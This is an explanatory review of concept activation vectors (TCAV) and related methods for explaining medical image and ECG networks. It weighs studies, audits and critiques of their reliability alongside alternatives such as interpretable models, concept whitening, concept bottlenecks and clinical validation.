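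Graziani and colleagues checked their vectors on images they hadn't used for fitting. This check, like CAV accuracy, doesn't show whether the network uses the concepts. They left testing how the explanations affect doctors to future work.

They also applied the method to retinopathy of prematurity, a disease of the retinal blood vessels in babies born early. Vectors for the width, curvature and twisting of the vessels predicted these measurements fairly well, with an R² of up to 0.81. But the network's only input was a black-and-white outline of the vessels, so we should expect its activations to reflect their shape.

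A larger study of breast cancer used ordinary CAVs. In *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning* (2021), Gamble, Jaroensri and colleagues trained three networks to predict whether a tumour has the oestrogen receptor, the progesterone receptor or a protein called HER2. These biomarkers help doctors choose a treatment. Laboratories usually detect each one with its own special stain, but the networks used only routinely stained slides. Gamble and colleagues wanted to know which visible tissue features the predictions depended on.

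Experienced breast pathologists helped them choose six concepts:

- high-grade cancer
- low-grade cancer
- invasive lobular cancer, a type that often grows in lines of single cells
- ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts
- a scar-like reaction in the tissue around the tumour
- immune cells inside the tumour

The researchers took at least 100 small image patches per concept from areas that pathologists had marked, and trained 20 classifiers per concept to distinguish these patches from random ones. Low-grade cancer was associated with positive predictions for the oestrogen receptor, and immune cells with negative ones. High-grade cancer was associated with negative predictions for the progesterone receptor. For HER2, low-grade and lobular cancer were associated with negative predictions.

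Most of these results match what pathologists already knew. They also broadly agree with two other analyses by Gamble and colleagues. In one, the team sorted similar-looking tumour patches into 25 groups, and five pathologists described the groups without knowing the networks' predictions. In the other, pathologists reviewed saliency maps, which highlighted low-grade tumour and lines of cancer cells in patches with positive predictions for the two hormone receptors.

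This agreement makes the explanations more credible, but it is mostly evidence that they are plausible. Low-grade tumours usually have the oestrogen receptor, so a vector built from low-grade patches may also point towards other features of receptor-positive tissue, and could get a high score even if the network ignored grade. The study's main results don't include a test on a network known to use, or to ignore, one of the six concepts.

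The groups of similar patches also showed that the networks mostly classified tumours containing a lot of mucus as lacking both hormone receptors, although earlier studies found that most such tumours have them. TCAV couldn't have detected this because a doctor can use it to test only the listed concepts, and mucus wasn't one of the six.

### AiTiALVSD, a test for a weak heart

AiTiALVSD is software from the Korean company Medical AI that looks for signs of a weakly pumping heart in an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. It estimates whether the left ventricle, the main pumping chamber, ejects 40% or less of its blood with each beat. Doctors normally measure this with an ultrasound scan, which is slower and more expensive. *Transparent and Robust Artificial Intelligence-Driven Electrocardiogram Model for Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (Lee, Jang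 and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the software on 681 patients at one Korean hospital. Several of the researchers work for Medical AI. The software detected 89.8% of the patients with weak hearts and correctly cleared 94.0% of the others.

Lee and colleagues then used TCAV to ask whether the network relies on ECG findings that cardiologists associate with heart failure. They built nine concepts from the labels in a public ECG collection. The scores were high, especially in the first of the network's four main blocks of layers:

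| Concept | TCAV score in the first block |
|---|---|
| Left bundle branch block (a delay in the signal to the left ventricle) | 0.984 |
| Atrial fibrillation or flutter (abnormal rhythms of the upper chambers) | 0.974 |
| Abnormal T wave | 0.964 |
| Abnormal Q wave | 0.926 |
| Prolonged QT interval | 0.922 |
| Left axis deviation | 0.816 |

They conclude that the model's reasoning resembles a cardiologist's. The evidence for this is weaker than the high scores make it seem, because they chose all nine concepts for their known link to heart failure. Their only control was a concept made from random ECGs, which they report had little importance in the first and last blocks. They could have learned more by also testing a real property that shouldn't affect the prediction, such as the hospital where the ECG was recorded. If that had also scored 0.9, the other scores would have been little evidence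 of cardiologist-like reasoning. A vector that simply separated abnormal ECGs from ordinary ones might score high when labeled as any of the nine concepts.

Lee and colleagues also take the high scores to mean that the network prioritizes these conditions. But TCAV scores don't measure the size of an effect, so a step towards left bundle branch block might raise the prediction only slightly in nearly all the ECGs.

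The patients came from a study that Medical AI needed for approval by Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety. Lee and colleagues don't report the ministry's decision, so their paper doesn't show whether AiTiALVSD was authorised. The Korean newspaper 머니투데이, in *심초음파 없이 심부전 AI 진단..메디컬에이아이, 케냐 연구 성과* (2026), reports that American and Kenyan researchers tested it on 1,444 adults at eight Kenyan institutions, where it detected 95.6% of the cases. This is evidence that it is accurate in a very different population, but it has no bearing on whether the concept scores are right.

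Lee and colleagues describe the software's output as a number from 0 to 100, with 9.7 or more indicating a high risk. It doesn't include concept scores. They suggest that a future version could display labels such as "features suggestive of LBBB" (left bundle branch block). TCAV can't supply such a label for one patient, because its score describes a whole class. The label could also mislead doctors, because it might show only that the ECG contains the pattern, not that the prediction depended on it.

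Lee and colleagues propose saliency maps and similar methods for individual patients, though concept vectors were supposed to improve on these methods. *Detection and prognostic stratification of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, a later study of AiTiALVSD, also used saliency maps. All of its 2,813 patients had left bundle branch block, and 41% had a weak heart. A class-wide score for left bundle branch block would not help distinguish the patients with weak hearts from the rest, since they all have the block.

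### Testing a suspicion

Kim and colleagues call TCAV a useful tool for an analyst, and Gamble and colleagues describe it as driven by hypotheses. An analyst who suspects that a network relies on a certain property collects examples of it and gets a result that makes the suspicion more or less likely. This description is more modest and easier to defend than the idea that TCAV reveals how a model reasons.

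The method can be particularly helpful with shortcuts that a saliency map can't locate, such as the colour balance of a whole photograph. An analyst can collect photographs with a yellow tint and calculate a score for "yellow tint" as easily as for "ink". Kim and colleagues used the method to find that a standard image network associated aprons with women, although nobody had trained it to recognise gender. Graziani and colleagues suggest checking whether medical networks rely on watermarks and printed text before hospitals use them.

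Analysts can also set conditions for taking a result seriously. *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (2023) calculated 100 TCAV scores for each combination of network, layer, concept and diagnosis. It considered a concept only if the classifier behind the vector was more than 70% accurate, and counted a result only if it was consistent across the 100 scores.

The result also has to lead to a test on the network itself. When Graziani and colleagues studied a network that reads handwritten digits, their scores indicated that it was more likely to misread a vertically stretched 3 as a 5, 7 or 9. Anyone can check this by stretching some 3s and running the network again. A similar test for the retinopathy network would be to edit HMA out of level 1 photographs and see whether the network still graded them as level 2.

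## The case for using them only with added checks

Scores that match medical knowledge, like those in the ECG and retinopathy studies, are easy to accept without asking what the vectors behind them represent. Nicolson and colleagues think analysts should ask that first. They describe three properties of concept vectors that can make a TCAV score misleading, and suggest a check for each:

- Vectors for the same concept in different layers do not have the same effect on the network.
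- A vector labelled with one concept can also carry another, which they call entanglement.
- A vector can depend on where in the picture the concept appears.

Nicolson and colleagues released the paper in 2024 and published the journal version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. They write that these properties aren't necessarily surprising and that none is a reason to stop using CAVs.

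To study the properties, they needed networks whose use of concepts they already knew. They generated artificial pictures, called Elements, that each contain four objects with a colour, a shape and a texture. The network has to name all the classes in the picture, such as "striped triangles" or "solid red squares". Every combination of two or three attributes is a class, so a network can only be accurate if it represents each attribute and uses it correctly. The network for the standard version reached 99.98% accuracy on pictures it hadn't trained on.

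### Why two layers can give different answers

Suppose an analyst computes a vector for "stripes" at an earlier layer, v₁, and another at a later layer, v₂. Let a be the activations at the earlier layer, and f the part of the network that turns them into the later layer's activations. Nicolson and colleagues call the two vectors consistent if

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂ for every a

Adding v₁ to the earlier layer's activations must change the later layer's activations by exactly v₂ for every image. It would then have the same effect on everything after the later layer, including the logit, as adding v₂ to the later layer's activations directly.

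They prove that this is possible only for an unusual kind of function. Rearranging the equation gives v₂ = f(a + v₁) − f(a). The left side is the same for every a, so the right side can't change with a either, and its derivative must be zero:

f′(a + v₁) = f′(a)

The slope of f therefore repeats with every step of v₁. Any repeating slope is the sum of a constant average, M, and a repeating part that averages zero over one period. Integrating both parts gives

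f(a) = g(a) + Ma + b, where g(a + v₁) = g(a)

So f must be a linear part plus a function that is periodic in v₁. Substituting this into the first equation gives v₂ = Mv₁. The linear part can't be zero, because v₂ would then be zero and wouldn't be a direction.

With a single activation, f(a) = 2a + sin(2πa) has the right form for v₁ = 1, because the sine repeats with each step of 1 and f always rises by exactly 2. A step of 0.5 raises f by 1 if a starts at 0 but lowers it by 1 if a starts at 0.25, so no single v₂ would work for that step.

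A purely linear f also satisfies the condition, since a constant counts as a periodic function. But networks apply non-linear functions between their layers, such as replacing negative sums with zero. With that function, a step of 0.5 raises the result by 0.5 if the activation starts at 1, but changes nothing if it starts at −1. Nicolson and colleagues note that a network could in principle approximate a function of the required form, but think it unlikely that its period would match a CAV.

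Almost any non-linear network will fail this standard. TCAV requires much less, because it only counts how many sensitivities are positive. Two vectors can fail to satisfy the equation for every picture and still produce the same score. The proof therefore explains why layers can disagree, but we need experiments to find out how often they do.

### How often the layers disagree

Nicolson and colleagues first measured the gap between the two sides of the equation. They used vectors for "striped" in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and kept the steps small, at about 1% of the typical size of the activations. They also tested random vectors and searched for the later vector that would make the gap as small as possible. Ordinary CAVs left a smaller gap than random vectors but a larger one than the best vector found, which still left some gap. So the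 vectors in different layers have something in common but aren't interchangeable.

They suspect that each layer represents a different aspect of the concept. To illustrate this, they generated pictures that match the vectors for "car" as closely as possible. The pictures for earlier layers contained box-like shapes and nothing recognisable as a car, while those for later layers contained whole sections of cars. A high score for "car" at an early layer might therefore mean that the network responds to box-like shapes.

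TCAV scores sometimes conflict between layers. In Elements, the concept "cross" appeared to make the class "solid red squares" more likely at one layer and less likely at the next, although CAV accuracy was above 93% at both. In the ResNet50, "striped" raised the scores for tigers and leopards at a late layer, but TCAV detected no sensitivity to stripes at earlier layers. CAV accuracy for "striped" was above 96% at every layer tested, so high accuracy doesn't prevent such conflicts.

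To count such conflicts, Nicolson and colleagues compare each layer's score with the average score of random vectors at that layer. They then calculate

layer consistency = |2 × (share of layers above the random average − 0.5)|

This value is 1 if all the layers point the same way and 0 if they split evenly. With eight layers, a split of six to two gives 0.5. A value of 0.5 or less means that at least a quarter of the layers point the opposite way from the rest.

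| | Elements | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of a concept and a class | 690 | 96 |
| Average layer consistency | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Pairs with a consistency of 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |
| Pairs with an even split | 5.5% | 2.1% |

Most pairs are fairly consistent across layers. If each of eight layers fell above or below the random average at random, with equal probability, about 93% of pairs would have a consistency of 0.5 or less, compared with the 14% to 23% found. That is still a large share for a method that people might use to approve a medical device, and someone who tests only one layer can't tell whether their result comes from one of these inconsistent pairs. The percentages may also differ for medical networks, since the ImageNet figure comes from only six classes, such as "zebra" and "acoustic guitar".

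For this reason, Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing vectors at several layers. The analyst has some grounds for confidence if the layers agree, but *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (Nicolson, 2024) acknowledges that the recommendation doesn't help much when they disagree. Nobody has a principled way to decide which layer to trust, or to combine the sensitivities of several layers into one for the whole network.

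### Red triangles

Nicolson and colleagues call a vector for "red", for example, entangled with "triangle" if every picture of triangles lies further along it than every comparison picture. This definition doesn't allow for degrees of entanglement, so in practice they measure the cosine similarity of the two concepts' vectors, which is 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

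They trained networks on three versions of Elements. In the original version, any shape could be any colour. In an altered version, only triangles could be red, but they could also be blue or green. In an extreme version, all triangles were red and all red objects were triangles. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the original version and a small one in the altered version. In the extreme version, they were nearly as similar as two vectors for the same concept.

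They then calculated scores for the class "striped triangles", which does not depend on colour. In the original version, only "stripes" and "triangle" scored high. In the altered version, "red" did too. Yet the network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues think it was unlikely to be using colour. They conclude that "red" got a misleadingly high score because its vector also represented "triangle".

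This is probably right, but perfect accuracy doesn't prove it. In the altered version, everything red is a triangle, so redness is evidence that an object belongs to the class. A network could give redness a little weight and still classify all these pictures correctly. A stronger test would be to show the network red striped squares, which never occurred in its training data, and see whether the logit for "striped triangles" rises.

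Both explanations are a concern in medical imaging because signs of the same disease often occur together, as red and triangle did in the altered pictures. A high score for one sign could therefore be due to the other.

A vector can also be entangled with the absence of another concept. Vectors for different colours had negative similarities, so the vector for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green". The examples used to define a concept can also link it to another by accident. In the ResNet50, the vector for "sidewalk" was unusually similar to the one for "hedge", and many of the example pictures of hedges also showed a path or road beside them.

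The suggested check is a table of the cosine similarities between every pair of vectors. The analyst decides in advance which concepts should be related, then looks for pairs whose similarity doesn't match those expectations. For the nine ECG concepts that Lee and colleagues tested, such a table would be a quick way to examine the worry that every vector just represented "abnormal ECG".

### Where the concept is in the picture

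A layer's activations usually form a grid, so a CAV has a separate set of weights for each position. It can therefore represent "stripes on the left" instead of stripes in general. Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV spatially dependent if pictures with the concept in one place always lie further along it than pictures with the concept in another.

To look for this, they put the CAV back into the shape of the grid and calculate the length of the vector of weights at each position, which they call the spatial norm. Suppose a grid has a left and a right position with two activations each, and the CAV has the weights (0.6, 0.8) on the left and (0, 0) on the right. The spatial norms are 1 and 0. The gradient on the right is multiplied by zero, so the right position contributes nothing to the conceptual sensitivity.

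The maps closely matched where the objects were in the example pictures. When all the red objects were on the left, the norms for "red" were high on the left and almost zero elsewhere. When the red objects could be anywhere, a single vector's map could be patchy, and the patches evened out only when Nicolson and colleagues averaged the maps of 30 vectors, each with different comparison pictures.

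Spatial dependence can also be useful. For the class "striped triangles on the left", vectors for stripes and triangles on the left scored high, while those for the right often had no significant effect. This correctly showed that the network's predictions depended on position. A developer could test in the same way whether a network treats a shadow at the top of a lung differently from one at the bottom.

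### An audit of a melanoma network

Nicolson and colleagues then tried their checks on a medical problem modelled on a 2023 study of skin cancer diagnosis by Yan and others, which had used concept vectors at a single layer. That study's data weren't public, so Nicolson's team trained a ResNet50 to recognise melanoma in a public collection of skin pictures, where its area under the curve was 0.91.

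They took 12 clinical signs from another collection, which experts had labelled. Most of these signs have a regular form and a more suspicious irregular form, such as regular and irregular streaks. They also labelled three possible shortcuts themselves: rulers, dark corners and dark borders. Each concept had 70 example pictures and 30 vectors.

CAVs for the clinical signs were only 50% to 65% accurate when the comparison examples were random skin pictures, and guessing would give 50%. Nicolson explains that random pictures work only if the concept is fairly rare. These signs were common, so many of the comparison pictures probably contained them too. The team therefore switched to pictures that the experts had labelled "absent" for the sign. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%, still well below the 80% to 90% for the three shortcuts.

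The TCAV scores, however, looked reassuring. Irregular signs scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and many of the clinical signs had similar scores across layers. The shortcuts often had no significant effect. A developer who checked only these scores could have reported that the network uses much the same signs as a dermatologist and that rulers have little effect on its predictions.

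One warning sign was that the choice of comparison pictures hardly affected the scores. Vectors that barely beat guessing gave much the same scores as more accurate ones. If a vector that can hardly recognise irregular streaks still gets the expected score for them, something other than the streaks may be producing that score.

The similarity table contained a clearer warning. A mole's streaks can't be typical and atypical at once, so we might expect vectors for opposite forms of a sign to point in opposite directions, as those for different colours did in Elements. These are the average similarities at one late layer, from Nicolson's thesis:

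| Regular and irregular forms of | Random comparison pictures | "Absent" comparison pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Blood vessels | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Pigmentation | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Dots and globules | −0.03 | 0.10 |
| Streaks | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| Pigment network (a mesh of brown lines) | −0.01 | 0.13 |

With the "absent" pictures, all five pairs of opposites had a positive similarity, and opposites were often more similar to each other than to anything else. These similarities are small but larger than chance would typically produce, since two random directions in a layer with 100,000 activations usually have a similarity within about 0.003 of zero. Even two vectors for the same sign, computed with different comparison pictures, had an average similarity of only about 0.33 to 0.43.

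Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the vectors for opposite concepts became similar because they shared comparison pictures. Suppose, as a toy example, that one activation measures how visible the blood vessels are and another how irregular they are. Pictures without visible vessels are at (0, 0), those with regular vessels at (1, −0.5), and those with irregular vessels at (1, 0.5). Compared with the "absent" pictures, the vector for regular vessels is (1, −0.5) and the one for irregular vessels is (1, 0.5). Their cosine similarity is 0.6, because both point mostly in the direction of visible vessels. If the network's melanoma score depended only on how visible the vessels were, "irregular vessels" would get a high score even though irregularity made no difference.

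In this example, comparing irregular vessels directly with regular ones gives (0, 1), the direction the analyst wanted. Kim and colleagues' relative CAVs make this kind of comparison. Nicolson and colleagues tried only random and "absent" pictures, so we can't tell from their audit whether relative CAVs would have fixed the analysis.

The vectors from random pictures avoided this problem but may have had another. The vectors for four of the irregular signs (pigmentation, dots, streaks and pigment network) had similarities of 0.06 to 0.14 with one another. Perhaps these vectors all pointed partly towards "looks like melanoma", since suspicious signs tend to occur in the same moles. That would explain why such inaccurate vectors got the scores a dermatologist would expect, though nobody has tested this.

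The results for the shortcuts were more believable but not very informative. Spatial norms for dark corners were high in the corners, as expected, but those for dark borders were high only at the top, which suggested that the example pictures were lopsided. Nicolson and colleagues randomly flipped the pictures and recomputed the vectors. CAV accuracy rose for all three shortcuts and more of the scores became significant, but the maps for dark borders hardly changed.

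The scores for rulers indicated at one layer that a ruler makes a melanoma prediction more likely, and at a later layer that it makes one less likely. CAV accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the two layers, so it was no help in deciding which score to trust. There was weak evidence that the network was sensitive to dark corners, and those scores varied a lot from vector to vector.

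Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of vectors for the clinical signs can give meaningful TCAV scores. The vectors made with random pictures were too inaccurate, and those made with "absent" pictures represented something other than their labels. Some of the scores may still have been right by luck, since nobody knows which signs the network relied on.

### What other studies had checked

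Nicolson and colleagues also reviewed published work that used CAVs, including medical studies of skin lesions, breast cancer and tissue slides. Almost none had checked for any of the three properties. The few exceptions had computed vectors at more than one layer, which gives some protection against inconsistency between layers but doesn't detect entanglement.

They list two skin studies and one breast cancer study that could have benefited from all three checks. They think Pfau and colleagues should have considered entanglement and spatial dependence, and that Graziani and colleagues should have considered entanglement. Smooth, regular tissue tends to have low contrast, so the effects of contrast and of regular texture in Graziani and colleagues' breast cancer study may be the same effect.

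Most of the published medical scores come from vectors that nobody had checked in this way. Those scores may still be correct, and Nicolson and colleagues didn't repeat these analyses on the original networks.

### Whether the checks are enough

The melanoma audit is the best argument for this view, because the checks prevented a false conclusion. The scores were statistically significant in many cases, agreed across layers and matched medical knowledge. Without the accuracy figures and the similarity table, readers would have had little reason to doubt them.

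The audit is also a good reason not to rely on the method, because no medical explanation was left after the checks. A dermatologist who wanted to know whether the network looks at irregular streaks would have learned nothing about that, and the developer would have learned only that these vectors can't answer the question. That is better than a wrong answer, but it doesn't give people the explanation they wanted.

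The result might be better elsewhere, since this test used one network, 70 pictures per concept and subtle clinical signs. But subtle signs and small sets of labelled pictures are normal in medicine. Neither the melanoma vectors for clinical signs nor the chest X-ray vectors in the FastCAV study came near the 90% CAV accuracy that Nicolson and colleagues required in their work on Elements and ImageNet.

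The checks also lack clear passing thresholds. Nicolson and colleagues don't say how similar two vectors must be before an analyst should discard them, and the right limit probably depends on the concepts. Two signs of the same disease might have similar vectors because the vectors are bad or because the network really does treat the signs alike. Without a set limit, an analyst who wants a positive result can usually find a reason to accept borderline similarity scores.

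Passing one of the checks can create false confidence. In the audit, agreement between layers seemed to support the scores for the clinical signs, but the vectors at every layer came from the same pictures. If those pictures do not separate irregular vessels from visible vessels, the scores will probably be wrong in the same way at every layer, and so will still match. Rahman and colleagues propose a check on a network that is known to use a particular concept, which would catch some of these errors. Nicolson and colleagues had such networks for Elements but not for melanoma.

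### Attempts to repair the vectors

If the problems come from how analysts compute the vectors, a better calculation might remove them. *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) addresses the disagreement between layers by combining the vectors from all layers into one, then translating it back into a vector for each layer. On GoogLeNet, this cut the standard deviation of the scores for "dotted" and "zebra" across layers from 0.218 to 0.019.

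However, the training procedure penalises differences between the layers' scores, so their agreement is no evidence that the scores are right. In two of the three networks that He and colleagues tested, the combined vectors made the scores steadier but did not separate the two patterns, because the average score for zebras was at least as high for "zigzagged" as for "striped". All three networks classify everyday photographs, so the method's value for medical images is unknown.

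In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) address entanglement by computing all the vectors together, with a penalty for any pair that isn't perpendicular. They tested the method on photographs of faces, where "necktie" and "moustache" often occur together, and on artificial pictures of birds. The vectors became almost perfectly perpendicular and, on average, recognised their concepts nearly as well as before. Some, such as "pale skin", improved, while others, such as "young", got worse.

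They also tested whether the new vectors were better for removing a shortcut. They printed a timestamp on 40% of the pictures of blond people and on almost none of the others, so that a network would learn to associate timestamps with blond hair. A white box often appeared along with the timestamp. They then removed the timestamp direction from the network's activations. When they used the ordinary vector, this also removed useful information, and accuracy on unaltered pictures dropped sharply. When they used the perpendicular vector, the network did well on pictures with and without timestamps. This is stronger evidence than a similarity table because it comes from changing the network and measuring the effect.

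But making the vectors perpendicular wouldn't have fixed the melanoma audit. The vectors from random pictures were already close to perpendicular for opposite signs, yet they barely detected the signs. It also isn't obvious that the vectors for the regular and irregular forms of a sign should be perpendicular, since a mole that becomes more irregular also becomes less regular. Erogullari and colleagues didn't test medical images.

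### Where a noisy method can still help

The case for using concept vectors with added checks is strongest when a person can quickly test each suggestion on the network. Nicolson's thesis includes a version called TextCAVs, which makes a vector from a word or sentence instead of example pictures. It takes the text's representation from a model trained on both pictures and text, and converts it into the activations of the network under study. The explanations are noisy, but trying a new concept takes almost no work.

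Nicolson entered TextCAVs in a competition to find faults that the organisers had planted in an image network. One fault made the network more likely to label a picture "cicada" if it contained a fork. TextCAVs came third when members of the public had to identify the known faults from fixed lists of concepts. The method also helped find all four secret faults, for which Nicolson could keep asking questions and trying new concepts. In the thesis, Nicolson treats this as a promising result that needs a proper user study.

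The competition was easier than a medical audit in one important way, because Nicolson could compare the faulty network with a clean one and look for concepts that mattered only to the faulty one. A hospital has no fault-free copy of the system it is thinking of buying.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a set of recommendations for software that analyses tissue slides, describes TCAV as promising but still mostly a research tool. It warns that the method's reliability depends heavily on the quality, number and variety of the concept examples. The melanoma audit also had problems with its concept examples.

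## The case against relying on them for medical decisions

Some critics think even careful checks wouldn't make concept vectors good enough for decisions about patients. They object to explanations of black boxes in general. Rudin wants models that people can understand directly instead, while Ghassemi and colleagues would accept a black box that had passed thorough tests on patients.

### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

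By "explanation", Rudin means a separate model that should reproduce most of a black box's behaviour. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every explanation of a black box is wrong for some inputs, because a perfect one would make the black box unnecessary.
2. Users can't tell which inputs those are. If one explanation in ten is wrong, they can't trust any particular explanation, or the model behind it.
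3. When the stakes are high, a hidden flaw costs more than the extra work of building an interpretable model.
4. An interpretable model can usually be about as accurate as the black box.

She concludes that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes.

TCAV doesn't quite fit Rudin's definition, because it makes no predictions of its own. A score of 0.75 can correctly describe a class and a vector. Rudin writes that many so-called explanations are really summary statistics and that "trends" would be a less misleading name, which is a fair description of a TCAV score. Her worry about undetectable errors applies again when a doctor uses the score for one patient. At 0.75, one patient in four is an exception, and the doctor can't tell from the score whether theirs is.

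Rudin also warns that anyone who explains a faulty black box must troubleshoot the explanation as well as the model. The melanoma audit had this problem because the vectors were too poor to show whether the network was at fault. But she accepts that explanations can expose errors. One network had learned to respond to the word "portable" on X-ray images, and she thinks an interpretable model, or even an explained black box, would have revealed this.

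The claim about accuracy is the hardest to defend for medical images. One of Rudin's main examples is a three-rule model that predicts rearrest from age, sex and past offences about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that needs more than 130 inputs. But age and past offences already mean something to people, unlike single pixels. For images, she points to networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a particular sparrow, and add up the similarities to choose a class. These were about as accurate as the networks they were based on, though harder to train.

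Rudin also argues that limited data usually allows many different models to be almost equally accurate, and that a large set of such models probably includes an interpretable one. Developers still have to find it, which she admits can be computationally hard. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue that a less accurate but interpretable system may sometimes serve patients better.

A practical objection to switching to interpretable models is that hospitals already have useful black boxes, and nobody can rebuild them all. Rudin concedes that interpretable models take effort and that many organisations have no one who can build them. She later proposed, with Chen and Bei, changing one layer of an existing network, which takes less work.

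### Concept whitening

In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) object that concept vectors work only if a layer represents different concepts separately. Developers don't normally train networks to do this, so there is no particular reason to expect it.

One possible problem is that all the activations lie far from zero. If pictures of beds average (10, 11) and pictures of aeroplanes average (11, 10), the directions from zero to these points have a cosine similarity of 0.995. This matters little for TCAV, because a CAV depends on the difference between concept and comparison examples, which cancels the shared offset. Chen and colleagues consider the problem fairly easy to fix.

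Correlated activations are a bigger problem. Suppose the activations for random pictures average (0, 0), and those for two unrelated concepts average (4, 3) and (3, 4). The difference-of-means method then produces CAVs with a cosine similarity of 0.96. If the gradient of the class logit is (1, 0), the sensitivities are 0.8 and 0.6, so both concepts appear to raise the logit.

Whitening transforms the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have the same spread. In this example, suppose the sum of the two activations has a standard deviation of 7, their difference has a standard deviation of 1, and the sum and difference are uncorrelated. Dividing each by its standard deviation moves the two concepts to (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular.

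Concept whitening then adds a rotation that lines up each concept with its own axis:

new activations = QᵀW(a − μ)

Here a is the list of activations, μ is their average, W is the whitening matrix and Q is the rotation matrix. Training adjusts Q to maximize the average value of each concept's examples on that concept's axis, and alternates this with training on the network's ordinary task. As with TCAV, the concept examples can come from a separate dataset.

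Chen and colleagues replaced one normalisation layer in each of several trained networks that classify scenes. After one more pass through the training data, accuracy was within one percentage point of the original. This partly answers the objection about existing models. However, a hospital that buys a closed product can't alter its layers, and any altered network would need new medical tests.

In one of the networks, before whitening, the activations of pictures of different concepts were 0.94 times as similar to each other as those of pictures of the same concept. Whitening reduced this ratio to 0.35, while training the layer to classify the concepts without whitening it reduced the ratio only to 0.85. A layer can therefore contain enough information to recognise concepts and still represent them similarly. These ratios compare the activations of pictures, not CAVs, so they may exaggerate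 the problem for TCAV. In a more direct comparison, the whitened axes were generally better than TCAV's vectors at ranking pictures of a concept above other pictures.

The medical evidence is thin. Chen and colleagues applied the method to 9,058 images of skin lesions, with two concepts: a patient under 20 and a lesion at least 10 mm wide. They chose these because the labels were available, and neither is much like the subtle signs on which the melanoma audit failed. Many signs of the same disease occur together, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that removing all correlation may be too strict for concepts that naturally do so, such as "airplane" and "sky".

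An axis can also have a misleading label. In an early layer, the pictures that scored highest on the "airplane" axis mostly showed a white or grey object on a blue background. The layers after the whitened one also remain a black box, so concept whitening doesn't fully meet the standard Rudin sets for high-stakes decisions.

### Concept bottleneck models and their faults

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, such as irregular streaks in a mole, and then makes its diagnosis from those predictions alone. A doctor can see which concepts the model used and compare them with the image. But the model may get the concepts wrong and still reach the correct diagnosis.

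In *ReCAP*, Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues (2026) measured how often correct diagnoses rest on wrongly predicted concepts, using five collections of medical images: retinal photographs, breast ultrasound scans, skin images, knee X-rays and blood smears. The strongest existing method they tested was Generative IP, which checks one concept at a time until it can make a diagnosis. On average, 27.07% of its correct diagnoses rested on at least one wrongly predicted concept.

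| Method | Average number of concepts used | Correct diagnoses with at least one wrong concept | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck model | 11.6 | 46.4% | 84.5% |
| Generative IP | 4.7 | 27.1% | 83.8% |
| ReCAP | 2.0 | 9.6% | 85.8% |

The result probably makes the ordinary bottleneck model look better than it is, because Nahiduzzaman and colleagues checked only the concepts with the largest weights in its diagnosis. They checked about as many as ReCAP used, but the ordinary model used all its concepts.

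ReCAP, their own method, gives no answer when it is too uncertain about a concept. It picks the concepts that best separate cases with different diagnoses, then drops any that don't affect the result. Much of the improvement probably comes from using fewer concepts. If each concept prediction had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, an explanation with two concepts would contain an error about 10% of the time, and one with twelve about 46% of the time. Shorter explanations don't account for all of the improvement, because on the blood smears ReCAP remained over 90% reliable when it could use up to ten concepts, while the other methods generally got worse.

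These errors differ from those that affect CAVs. If a bottleneck model wrongly detects irregular streaks and uses them to diagnose melanoma, its explanation correctly describes how it reached the diagnosis but is wrong about the patient. A dermatologist who looks at the mole may notice the mistake. A mislabelled CAV is a mistake about what a direction inside the network represents, so nobody can find it by looking at the patient. Bottleneck models therefore seem easier to check, but this helps only if doctors do check them.

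The bottleneck also discards any information its concepts don't capture. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues assume that the true concepts contain everything in the image that matters for the diagnosis, but note that predicted concepts may lose some of this information. The assumption would have failed for Gamble and colleagues' breast cancer concepts, which didn't include mucus.

### The argument for validation

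Ghassemi and colleagues don't require the model to be interpretable. Ghassemi has since developed a similar position with 48 other researchers in a position paper, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. The argument has these premises:

- A doctor needs to know whether the model is right about one particular patient.
- An explanation shows at most what the model responded to. The doctor must judge whether that was a good reason, and people tend to assume that the model used whatever they would have used themselves.
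- Researchers rarely test how often explanations are right, so doctors don't know how far to trust them.
- Tests on patients do measure how often the model is right, even if nobody understands how it works.

Current explanations therefore can't justify a decision about one patient, and thorough validation protects patients better. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi also worries that people trust explainable AI more even when it is less accurate.

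Concept vectors give the doctor a clinical word instead of a coloured patch, but the doctor has to trust that the word is right. A TCAV score describes a class, so by this argument it should not be used as a reason for a decision about one patient, though developers can still use it as a tool.

However, validation detects only the failures that occur in its sample. If a fault affects one patient in 1,000, a study the size of the AiTiALVSD study (681 patients) has about an even chance of including no affected patients. If one does appear, the error will probably look like any other. A test without marked skin would also have missed the dermatology network's problem with surgical ink, which a concept vector for ink might have exposed.

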